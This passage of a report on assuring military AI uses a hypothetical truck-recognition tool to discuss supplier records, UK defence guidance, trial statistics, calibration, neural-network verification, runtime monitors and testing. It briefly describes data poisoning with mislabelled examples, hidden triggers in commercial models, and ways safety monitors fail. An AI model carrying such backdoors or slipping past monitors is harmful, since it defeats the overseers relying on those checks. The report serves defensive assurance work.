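Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from the rules, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. Most of the models did relatively well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models could find and describe some flaws, but they sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to be useful. The researchers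 concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what a language model could do now. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which don't show whether a review would have stopped a bad system from entering service. A language model that reads only the file also can't discover that the analysts work at night unless somebody has recorded it there.

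### Whether cases improve decisions

Accident inquiries are a poor way to find out whether safety cases work, because they examine the cases that failed and not the ones that prevented an accident. They do show that a bad case can be worse than none, since Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases had given people a false sense of security.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues treat how to assess the method's effectiveness as an open question. They want studies to first establish what people need from a safety case, then explain step by step how writing one is supposed to meet those needs, and only then measure whether it does and at what cost. They also ask which research methods would be suitable and feasible. The step-by-step explanation matters because a case might help in different ways. Writing it might lead engineers to find hazards, or reading it might lead officials to refuse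 a weak system, and a study of one effect would reveal little about the other.

An experiment on the officials would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same results for the truck tool, one as an ordinary test report and the other as a structured case with defeaters. Both versions would hide the same serious flaw, such as test footage filmed from the wrong angle, and the researchers would count how many officials in each group approved the tool. They would also need a version with no flaw, since a format that led officials to reject everything would be as bad as one that led them to approve everything.

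## Evidence from development records and suppliers

Records could settle two defeaters in the truck tool's case. A flight log could show whether any test clips came from flights that also supplied training data, and a version history could show whether the supplier had updated the model without telling the unit. Watching the tool at work would not reliably reveal either problem. The supplier usually holds both records, so the evidence depends on what it kept and is willing to share.

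### What each record can support

A record of where the training data came from guards against footage that is unsuitable for the task or has been tampered with. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires teams to record provenance from collection until the AI takes the data in. For the truck tool, the record would list each flight's place, date, height and camera, and everyone who has held the footage since. A reviewer could then see that no drone flew over snow, or that an unvetted subcontractor kept the files for a month. During that month, an adversary could have carried out data poisoning by planting misleading examples, such as trucks with a particular marking labelled "bus". A gap in custody weakens the claim that nobody interfered with the data, though it does not prove poisoning.

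Labelling records guard against a tool that learns its labellers' mistakes. The same mistakes can also corrupt the test, because testers score the tool against labels too. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 vehicles and each calls 100 of them military trucks, but they pick only 50 in common. They agree on 900 of the 1,000 vehicles, or 90 percent, mostly because trucks are rare. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

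κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here chance alone would produce agreement on 82 percent of vehicles, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are right, since people with the same training can share the same misconception. The ministry wants accurate labels, but its rules on data do not prescribe a measure of agreement, so a buyer who wants one should ask for it.

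Records of how developers separated training and test data help a reviewer judge whether a model scored well only because the test footage was nearly the same as its training footage. Developers can easily cause this overlap by accident with video, because consecutive frames look almost the same. If they shuffle all the frames and set aside one in five for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set. Keeping all the footage from a flight in the same set avoids this, and a reviewer can check the split from a list of the flight numbers in each set.

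In the ministry's scheme, developers use "test data" to decide when they have trained a model enough, and a separate team uses "verification data" to check the result. A supplier's score on test data may therefore come from footage that guided development. The ministry also wants teams to collect verification data separately where possible, because splitting one dataset leaves the same gaps in every part. For example, if the cameras filmed at a slant on every flight, the verification data would have no footage from other angles.

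Version records help teams catch an update that improves one ability and damages another. Suppose version 3 of the truck tool finds 92 of every 100 trucks in desert and 60 of every 100 in forest. Version 4, after more training on forest footage, finds 84 and 80. On a test with equal numbers of desert and forest trucks, the overall rate rises from 76 to 82 percent. The supplier could truthfully report an improvement, even though the new version would be worse for a unit in the desert. The ministry requires teams to test old behaviours as well as new ones after an update, and to control versions of the data as strictly as versions of the AI.

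Finally, testing a tool on the hardware used in the field guards against fielding one that works only in the laboratory. A workstation might process 30 frames a second and a field laptop only five. A truck that crosses a gap between buildings in half a second would appear in 15 frames on the workstation but only two or three on the laptop. Cameras matter too, and the ministry gives matching sensors as an example of what makes training data accurate. If a team demonstrates performance on a system other than the fielded one, it must analyse and address the differences.

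### The CETaS system card

Developers often present such records in a model card, a short file on a model's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. A system card covers all the models and other components in a finished system. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) presents a system card for British national security bodies that buy AI. Powell and Oswald, of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, designed it using interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia and a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

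Their main complaint about existing cards is that these mix claims with evidence. One official told them "it is possible for people to just write down an opinion". Their template therefore puts a column for evidence beside each instruction. It has six parts:

| Part | Evidence the template calls for |
|---|---|
| Summary | Version, purpose and how heavily the organisation relies on the system; separate names for those who complete the card and those who review it; dates of the next update and review |
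| Mission and legal compliance | Who will use the system and for what; prohibited uses; why it beats options without an algorithm; the legal basis; the licence or contract |
| Supply chain | Which organisation did each stage of the work, with a contact; the origin of data, hardware, computing power and models; site visits, supplier questionnaires and checks on the supplier's other customers |
| Performance and security | Results at different decision thresholds, with reasons for each measure; behaviour on unfamiliar inputs; live incident rates; reports from people who tried to attack the system; remaining security risks |
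| Ethics | How the team dealt with fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Continuing requirements | Training for users; monitoring; a way to report errors; a timetable for updates and reviews |

The buyer completes the part on mission and law without the supplier. Much of that part concerns warrants and surveillance powers, so an army would have to rewrite it for a targeting tool. The four ethical headings come from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Powell and Oswald meant them as placeholders until the national security bodies agree on their own principles.

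The completed card, which Powell and Oswald call an assurance case, is closer to a well-organised file of evidence. They considered structured arguments but judged them onerous to write and hard to compare between systems. A standard card makes gaps easier to spot, such as an empty box under "data". But the commander's legal adviser would still have to work out whether the results in the performance box support the claim about ambulances. People can also enter opinions in the evidence column, and the companion guidance meant to define acceptable evidence was left for later work. Powell and Oswald illustrated the framework with hypothetical cases and recommended trials on real ones.

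### Making suppliers provide the evidence

The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, an entry in a government catalogue of assurance techniques, acknowledges that the approach relies on suppliers who may be reluctant to share information. Copyright worries and trade secrets both discourage them. Powell and Oswald's answer is to put the duty to disclose into the contract, with clauses that would:

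- let the buyer or an independent third party carry out audits and spot checks, if necessary by examining the supplier's intellectual property in escrow, where a trusted outsider holds it;
- require a trail of evidence on the source of each dataset;
- require the supplier to report and fix faults, and to preserve a copy of the system as it was when harm occurred;
- oblige the supplier to disclose its results on accuracy and bias;
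- reveal other customers who might raise security concerns, and limit how the supplier uses the buyer's data to improve its product.

They left the drafting to government lawyers and pointed to model clauses from the City of Amsterdam and the European Union. In the United States, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 also places demands on AI vendors through contracts.

A preserved copy of the model is especially useful for AI systems because investigators cannot reconstruct a failure if the supplier has since overwritten the model. A warranty is much weaker evidence. If a supplier refuses to reveal its training data but warrants that the data are sound, the buyer has grounds to sue if they are not, but almost no information about the data.

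British defence bodies have found contracts difficult. In the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how its organisations govern AI, they describe a pressing need for more consistent contract terms and for qualified staff, and they found that suppliers vary in capability. Buyers now have less time to make up for a supplier's poor records. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a three-month fast lane that the ministry opened in April 2026 for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Procurement had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. A supplier can't recreate two years of labelling records in three months, so it needs to have kept them from the start.

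Keeping records up to date also costs money. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of a US toolkit for responsible AI, prompts buyers to check that they and the vendor have budgeted for creating and updating the cards. Without that money, the card on file may still describe version 3 when the unit is using version 5.

### The Defence AI Centre's Handbook

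External suppliers to British defence must meet the same standards as the ministry's own developers, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The Defence AI Centre published its *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026 to help teams and suppliers put JSP 936 into practice. In *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker writes that suppliers should expect to show four things.

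- They considered the needs and limits of the people who use the system or feel its effects, from the first definition of the problem through to use.
- They keep a model card that records the model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and they revise it as the model changes.
- They can supply evidence about the whole system, through data cards and system cards as well as the model card.
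- They repeat their assurance work throughout the system's life, using the Handbook's templates and checklists.

The Handbook's emphasis on the whole system suits the truck tool, because the model could have an excellent model card even if the analysts' screen hid half of the model's boxes. The Handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote, so suppliers had less guidance on the questions a legal adviser would ask.

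JSP 936 also requires developers to argue convincingly that other people's software, libraries and data have not undermined confidence in the result. Many suppliers will find this harder, because most AI developers build on such components. A small company that starts from a downloaded model, for example, may know little more than the army about how that model was trained.

### Why outside assurers struggle

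A buyer without enough expert staff can pay an outside firm to examine a supplier's evidence or test its product. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, studied this market for CETaS with support from Imperial College London. They reviewed government guidance and public information and held 15 interviews with officials and industry providers between August and October 2025.

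Demand for assurance is growing because organisations want to use more AI and fear errors that could kill people or damage public trust. Buyers also want to separate real capability from marketing, and some are wary of vendors' safety claims because the vendors are judging their own products. Buyers turn to outsiders when they lack the skills or money to do the assurance themselves, or when they want an independent test. Interviewees said JSP 936 had helped to guide discussions of assurance.

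The need for outside help varies between organisations. British intelligence agencies adopted AI early and do most of their assurance themselves. GCHQ built a repository called Bailo, in which each model card goes through a technical review and a policy review. Defence has long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but interviewees called its AI assurance "nascent", and several considered outside help critical. The defence ministry has set up an AI Model Arena, where suppliers compete to demonstrate their models.

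Outside assurers face several obstacles. They often have little access to training data or to details of how the armed forces will use a system, and secrecy rules limit the work to firms with security clearances. Guidance is too general for them to know what standard to assess against. Without a certification scheme, good assurers find it hard to prove their quality, and short contracts give them little reason to invest. Some buyers also assume that any system they procure has already been assured.

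Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and some interviewees sell assurance, so they have an interest in reporting demand for it. The finding about access is more convincing because Powell and Oswald had heard in 2023 that suppliers were reluctant to share information. The supplier knows what is in the training data but is not independent, and outside assurers often cannot see that data. They can still record new footage and test the tool on it, but they cannot confirm the supplier's account of how it made the tool.

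### Commercial general-purpose models

The buyer of a commercial language model is often in the outside assurer's position. For example, a headquarters might use one to condense analysts' truck sightings into a daily summary. The supplier trained the model on an enormous collection of text that it will not disclose, runs the model on its own servers and may update it at any time.

Large developers do publish system cards. Powell and Oswald found OpenAI's card for GPT-4 long and loosely structured, which made it hard for readers to notice what was missing. Such cards are still useful, especially where a company admits a weakness, since it has little commercial reason to invent one. The headquarters can sort its claims like this:

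| Claim | What the headquarters can do |
|---|---|
| The training data are lawful and free of planted material | Drop the claim unless the supplier opens its records to an auditor. Testing cannot replace them, because a planted trigger might respond only to a phrase that no tester tries. |
| The model did not meet the test material in training | Drop any claim that rests on published benchmarks it cannot check. Write new reports for the test and keep them private. |
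| Summaries preserve the number, type and location of trucks | Test this on the unit's own kind of reports. |
| The model in use is the one that passed the test | Support this with a file check if the unit holds its own copy. Otherwise, get a contract for a fixed version and notice of changes, or limit the claim to the date of the test. |
| Staff check each summary against the original reports | Support this fully from the unit's own logs and trials. |

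Repeated testing gives only partial protection against silent updates. Suppose the headquarters runs the same 100 old reports through the model every morning, and an update introduces an error that affects one report in 100. If each report independently has that chance of triggering the error, the morning check will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The supplier might also keep the test reports and train on them, which is another reason to restrict its use of the buyer's data.

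*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an opinion piece on the website of the trade body techUK, argues that control over AI depends not just on where a system runs but on being able to verify independently what it does. Its example is the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use. The general point is sound, but the piece understates the importance of hosting. A unit that runs its own copy can at least prevent unannounced updates, even if it never sees the training data.

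Under JSP 936, the official who owns the risk must have appropriate access to information about an existing model before reusing it, including its known errors and weaknesses. The ministry accepts that its teams may need to do extra assurance work where a supplier's evidence falls short. If the uncertainty still presents too much risk, they must not adopt the AI. Using a model with missing records could probably be justified if it writes summaries that staff check line by line, but would be much harder to justify if its output goes straight to artillery.

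### Identical records, different tools

A careful process makes a good tool more likely, but as with the Air Force's target-recognition program, only running the tool shows how often it fails. This would be true even if the records were perfect. Suppose a supplier trains the tool twice with the same footage, labels, code and computers. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order, so the two models will probably differ. They might find the same number of trucks in open desert, while one misses far more under camouflage nets. Their records would match except for the random settings, and no reviewer could tell from those settings which model to give the brigade. Someone would have to run both models on footage of trucks under nets and count how many each one misses.

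## What statistics and formal proof can establish

Testers have to count misses over enough trucks to tell a good model from a bad one. A model that misses one netted truck in 100 will most likely find all of the first 20 in a test, and a tester who stops there could think it perfect. A calculation gives the number of trucks needed to support a claim about the miss rate, but it relies on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy in war.

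### How many trials a claim needs

If a tool makes an error with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more at 95 percent confidence, testers need enough clean trials that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 independent trials without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The number of trials needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the error rate, so showing that the rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

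Here, "95 percent confidence" means that a tool with an error rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. The chance that a tool that passes has an error rate below p also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

A test that allows no errors will reject many good tools. A tool with an error rate of 0.1 percent, one-tenth of the claimed limit of 1 percent, would make at least one error in 299 trials about 26 percent of the time. Testers can allow one error instead, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim. The good tool would fail this longer test only about 8 percent of the time. Testers must choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan 299 trials and extend the test to 473 after seeing one error, a tool with a 1 percent error rate has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

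The brigade's claim that the tool boxes 90 of every 100 trucks is less demanding, but testing it still takes hundreds of trials. Suppose the tool finds 460 of 500 trucks, or 92 percent. A tool that finds only 90 percent of trucks would do at least that well in 7 or 8 percent of such tests, so this result narrowly fails to support the claim at 95 percent confidence. The legal adviser's claims can require much more testing. To show that the tool wrongly flags fewer than one ambulance in 10,000, testers would need to run it on footage of nearly 30,000 ambulances without one false flag.

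### Three assumptions, and what breaks them

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that testers draw them from the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same.

Trials from one flight are rarely independent, because the trucks share the same light, height and camera. Suppose 299 trucks come from ten flights, and the tool tends to get every truck on a flight right or every one wrong. The evidence then amounts to about ten independent trials, and ten trials without an error rule out only an error rate of 26 percent or more. An adversary makes errors even more likely to occur together, because once enemy crews learn that a certain net defeats the tool, they will put it on all their trucks.

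*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between tests could, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if assessors start with too little confidence in a system, a long enough run of successes will eventually lower their confidence further. This happens because an unreliable system can also produce a long run of successes if it has only met easy conditions so far.

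A move from desert to forest breaks the second assumption, and an adversary breaks it more thoroughly. Random trials measure an average error rate, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the tool does worst and creates them. Testers can't sample those conditions in advance because the enemy hasn't chosen them yet.

An update breaks the third assumption. The 299 clean trials were run on the old version, and anyone who wants to count them towards the new version has to argue that the new version is no worse.

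### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some claims need more trials than anyone could run. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

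Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs. For one program, the extrapolation implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. An army that took the majority answer from three truck models would probably have the same problem, especially if all three were trained on the same footage.

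Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior beliefs who watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failure. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

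They also reported test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long run without failures to be confident that it has not.

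A supplier's good record provides only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer starts with no prior belief, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is about 86 percent, far below the confidence that flight-control software needs.

These limits matter much less for the truck tool, whose commander can accept one miss in ten. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed to protect against the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

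### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this knowledge with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets its design goal. The calculation then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

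In their example, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was 10 percent confident would need 476 million.

The same formula works for the truck tool. Suppose an assessor wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no more than 1 percent, and the design goal is 0.1 percent.

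| Confidence before testing that the tool meets its goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 83 |
| 50 percent | 326 |
| 10 percent | 569 |

Good development evidence could therefore greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. The risk is that an assessor starts with 90 percent confidence because the supplier is persuasive. Such confidence is easier to defend for a simple safety component that engineers have checked by conventional methods than for a neural network.

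Starting beliefs that look neutral can also be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants to be 99 percent sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks. If the assessor treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. Under the conservative method, the assessor needs roughly 39,000 to 47,000. A single failure raises the first total to about 9,200 and the conservative total to between 52,000 and 63,000.

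Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more clean miles the car would need if it moved to another city after driving its 69 million in the first. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the car will be at least as safe in the new city, it needs about 19 million more. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, far more than in the first city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software. An army that moves a tool from an exercise to a war could seldom claim even 80 percent confidence that the tool will do no worse.

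Another response is to start small. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys a few vehicles and uses their safe operation to justify deploying more. Similarly, a brigade could give the truck tool to one company first. This limits the harm if the early confidence is wrong, but an enemy may wait until the tool is in wide use to develop countermeasures.

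### The same tool where trucks are rare

A measured error rate still does not tell a commander how many of the tool's flags will be correct. That also depends on the base rate, the proportion of vehicles in the area that really are military trucks. Suppose the tool flags 90 percent of military trucks and 5 percent of other vehicles:

| | Near a supply depot | On a civilian road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles filmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
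| Military trucks | 500 | 20 |
| Trucks flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Flags that are correct | 95% | 27% |

The tool has the same error rates in both places. The brigade wanted no more than one report in ten to be wrong. With these error rates, the tool can meet that limit by itself only where at least a third of the vehicles are military trucks. To meet it on the civilian road, the analysts would have to reject 47 of the 49 false flags without rejecting any of the 18 correct ones.

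Alternatively, the developers could try to reduce the false-alarm rate. They would need to cut it from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, without missing any more trucks, for nine in ten flags on the civilian road to be correct. To show that they had succeeded, they would need about 1,500 civilian vehicles in a row with no false flag, by the trial-count formula.

The base rate can fall even if the tool stays in the same place. If the enemy hides its trucks or loses most of them, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. A test report that gives the percentage of correct flags is therefore hard to use unless it also gives the mix of vehicles in the test.

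### When to believe a confidence score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the flags it raises with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Testers check this by grouping flags with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

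Suppose the truck tool gives 600 flags an average confidence of 95 percent, and 88 percent of them are correct. It gives another 400 flags an average of 70 percent, and 68 percent are correct. The gaps are 7 and 2 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2, or 5 points. An average can hide a large gap in a small group, so testers should separately check the scores that people will act on. High scores take a lot of data to check. By the earlier calculation, testers would need 299 flags with no errors to show that flags scored at 99 percent are correct at least that often.

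A perfectly calibrated tool can still be useless. If half of the vehicles are trucks, a tool that gives every vehicle a 50 percent chance of being a truck is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the analyst identify which vehicles are trucks.

Developers can often improve calibration by adjusting the scores using labelled examples kept out of training. The adjustment holds only for images like those examples. A network calculates its score from patterns it learned in training, and the score does not necessarily reflect how different an image is from the training data. An unfamiliar object can strongly match the learned pattern for "truck" and get a high score, as seems to have happened in the 2021 Air Force trial.

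A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration, even if every picture looks familiar. A tool that gave each flag 95 percent confidence would be well calibrated near the depot. On the civilian road, it would still give each flag 95 percent confidence, but only 27 percent of the flags would be correct.

Some proposals would make military decisions depend directly on these scores. Major Ayla Reed, in *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), recommends that the US military attach a measure of uncertainty to every piece of digital information, and that commanders set the minimum certainty for each kind of action. In Reed's example, a machine that is more than 95 percent certain of a space object's identity may update the official catalogue by itself. If it is 75 to 95 percent certain, it must look for supporting signals intelligence or ask a person to check.

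Such rules are clear and easy to audit, but they are only as good as the calibration of the scores. If the scores are too high on unfamiliar objects, the machine will act alone when a human check is most needed. Reed acknowledges that calibrated estimates become harder to obtain as problems grow more complex, and that people can misread even good ones. A commander who adopts such a rule would need evidence from the area of operations that the scores were calibrated, and a reason to think they still are.

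### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing samples the possible inputs, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined set. A typical claim is that the tool will still recognise the truck in a particular picture after any change of up to 1 percent in the brightness of each pixel, a set of changes too large to test one by one.

The simplest method tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose one unit calculates 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is positive for every allowed input. A verifier repeats this through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for "truck" is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, the verifier has proved the claim. If the ranges overlap, it can divide the inputs into smaller sets and try again,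 or look for an input that disproves the claim.

Formal verification of a neural network can be very slow. Many networks use units that are either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good verifiers rule out most without checking them one by one. Benchmarks range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about that size, with five inputs, to image classifiers with millions of weights. For images, the specification usually covers small changes to individual pictures.

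Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers used standard formats for networks and specifications, and ran the tools on hardware of equal cost. Teams had to choose their settings before they saw the final test sets. The competition is good evidence that automated verification works on varied networks and properties, but a buyer still has to ask whether anyone has verified the network on offer, and for which property.

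For the truck tool, the main difficulty is specifying the property to prove. A proof about small changes in brightness does not cover a view from overhead, a net or a layer of snow, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a truck under a net. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a tool that labelled every picture "truck" would pass.

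In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made the more general point that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may not match the real world.

Proof and sampling can support each other. Testers could pick 299 pictures at random from recent flights and try to prove, for each one, that small shifts in brightness do not change the system's answer. If every proof succeeded, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that the same is true of at least 99 percent of pictures from flights like those.

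### Moving the burden to a simpler component

If engineers cannot prove enough about a neural network, they can add a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in use and limits or overrides it when set conditions are broken. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, which can be simple enough to verify by conventional means.

A small drone steered by an AI model must stay out of a no-fly zone. It flies at up to 20 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 50 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds up to 10 metres, and an error of up to 5 metres in its estimated position adds up to 5 more. Engineers can prove, without knowing anything about the AI model, that a monitor that takes over and brakes 65 metres from the boundary will keep the drone out, but the proof depends on those figures. If an enemy jams satellite navigation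 and the position estimate is wrong by 100 metres, the drone can enter the zone even though the monitor is working as designed.

Bloomfield and colleagues' safety-monitor template for Dstl divides monitoring among three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For the truck tool, an environment guard could switch off the boxes when the camera angle is outside the tested range. A health guard could check that the video is arriving on time, and a behaviour guard could flag a box that jumps across the screen. The case must also show that the guards are adequate together and that the recovery action is safe. Switching off the boxes is safe only if the analysts notice and search the whole picture themselves.

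A monitor like this cannot catch an error that stays within its limits. If the tool labels a bus as a military truck in good light and at a familiar angle, the label will pass all three checks. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have to tell buses from trucks, and if engineers could write simple rules for that, the army would not need the neural network.

Engineers could use a second neural network as the monitor, but they would then have to assure that network too. Suppose the first model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses one dangerous error in 100. The combined rate is one in 100,000 if their failures are independent. If both use the same camera and fog obscures its view, they could fail on the same cases, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

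Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how to assess a monitor that decides whether to allow each action or intervene. They found that the monitor's log must record false alarms and missed dangers separately. A log that records only "failure" can make the monitor look more reliable than the evidence justifies, because it hides whether the failure was a kind that a good monitor should almost never have. In one of their examples, an assessor who knew the type of a single failure needed about 1,000 times as much further failure-free operation to regain confidence as one who did not, and with weaker prior evidence no amount was enough.

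False alarms are also hard to identify. If the monitor stops the drone and nothing bad happens, the stop may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented an accident. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, usually by simulation.

British military aviation relies heavily on this kind of design. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) called for AI that could affect airworthiness to show appropriate reliability and robustness, "including fail-safe modes". It acknowledged that suitable standards did not yet exist and told developers to follow existing safety principles in the meantime.

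The Military Aviation Authority's next notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), is more specific about design. It warns that AI may create safety risks that are difficult to quantify, and that the Authority cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them "without architectural mitigation". It says designers should, as far as practicable, make the system depend less on the AI, for example by using safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques" to limit what the whole system can do.

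The notice recommends that early machine-learning models stay fixed after training and that people use them only within defined conditions. These restrictions help satisfy two assumptions behind a trial count, that the system is unchanged and that the test matches its use. Systems that adapt in flight would be much harder to certify. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, the notice suggests measures such as manual overrides and "kill" switches to make up for missing assurance.

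Monitors do not replace the other evidence. The Military Aviation Authority still expects clear performance targets, and developers must show, with a confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the system meets them. It considers testing in all foreseeable conditions infeasible and no substitute for sound development. It also wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of the risk.

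The 2025 notice is guidance for AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It would apply to an AI autopilot on the drone, for which engineers can define limits such as height, speed and distance from a boundary. The truck tool only analyses the video, so it falls outside the notice's main scope. A monitor that kept the drone safely in the air would not stop a mistaken flag from reaching the artillery.

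## Evidence from tests, simulations and field trials

To find out how many of the truck tool's mistaken flags would reach the artillery, testers have to run it, eventually with real drones, analysts and headquarters staff. They usually begin with less realistic tests, because those cost less and let them try many more cases.

| Type of test | Truck tool | What it adds | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
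| Benchmark on stored data | Run the model on 10,000 labelled clips | Cheap, repeatable comparison of models and versions | Covers only what somebody has filmed and labelled |
| Simulation | Fly a simulated drone over a simulated valley | Rare or dangerous conditions, and the results of the system's own actions | Engineers must build the simulator and show that it is realistic |
| Mixed live and simulated trial | Fly a real drone and insert simulated trucks into its video | Real hardware, weather and delays | Needs range time, and the simulated part may be wrong |
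| Live trial | Film real trucks on a range, some of them hidden | Real targets and sensors | Allows few runs, under safety rules |
| Operational test with real units | Have the brigade's analysts use the tool against an opposing force | Ordinary users, workload and opponents who adapt | Ties up whole units, and makes it hard to tell what caused a result |

Recorded data work well for testing a tool that only labels pictures. They are much less useful for testing an autopilot, because a drone that turns left sees a different scene from one that turns right. Unlike a recording, a simulator can show both. UK Defence Journal's *BMT and AEUK test autonomous maritime system* describes how the engineering firm BMT used a simulator to test whether a naval navigation system obeyed the international rules for preventing collisions, without live trials at sea.

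Testing becomes much more expensive once equipment has to move. *TD4*, a 2021 Dstl requirement, offered up to £480,000 for one demonstration of combined synthetic and live drone testing. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes a US programme that took millions of dollars of flight time and months of planning among dozens of organisations to put AI in control of a fighter jet.

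Live activity can also improve the cheaper tests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a trial whose data the ministry expected to help developers build and validate algorithms. Dstl's *Virtual testing conducted alongside live activity at AWE* reports that a team ran virtual tests alongside a two-week Army experiment to gather evidence that the live activity could not provide.

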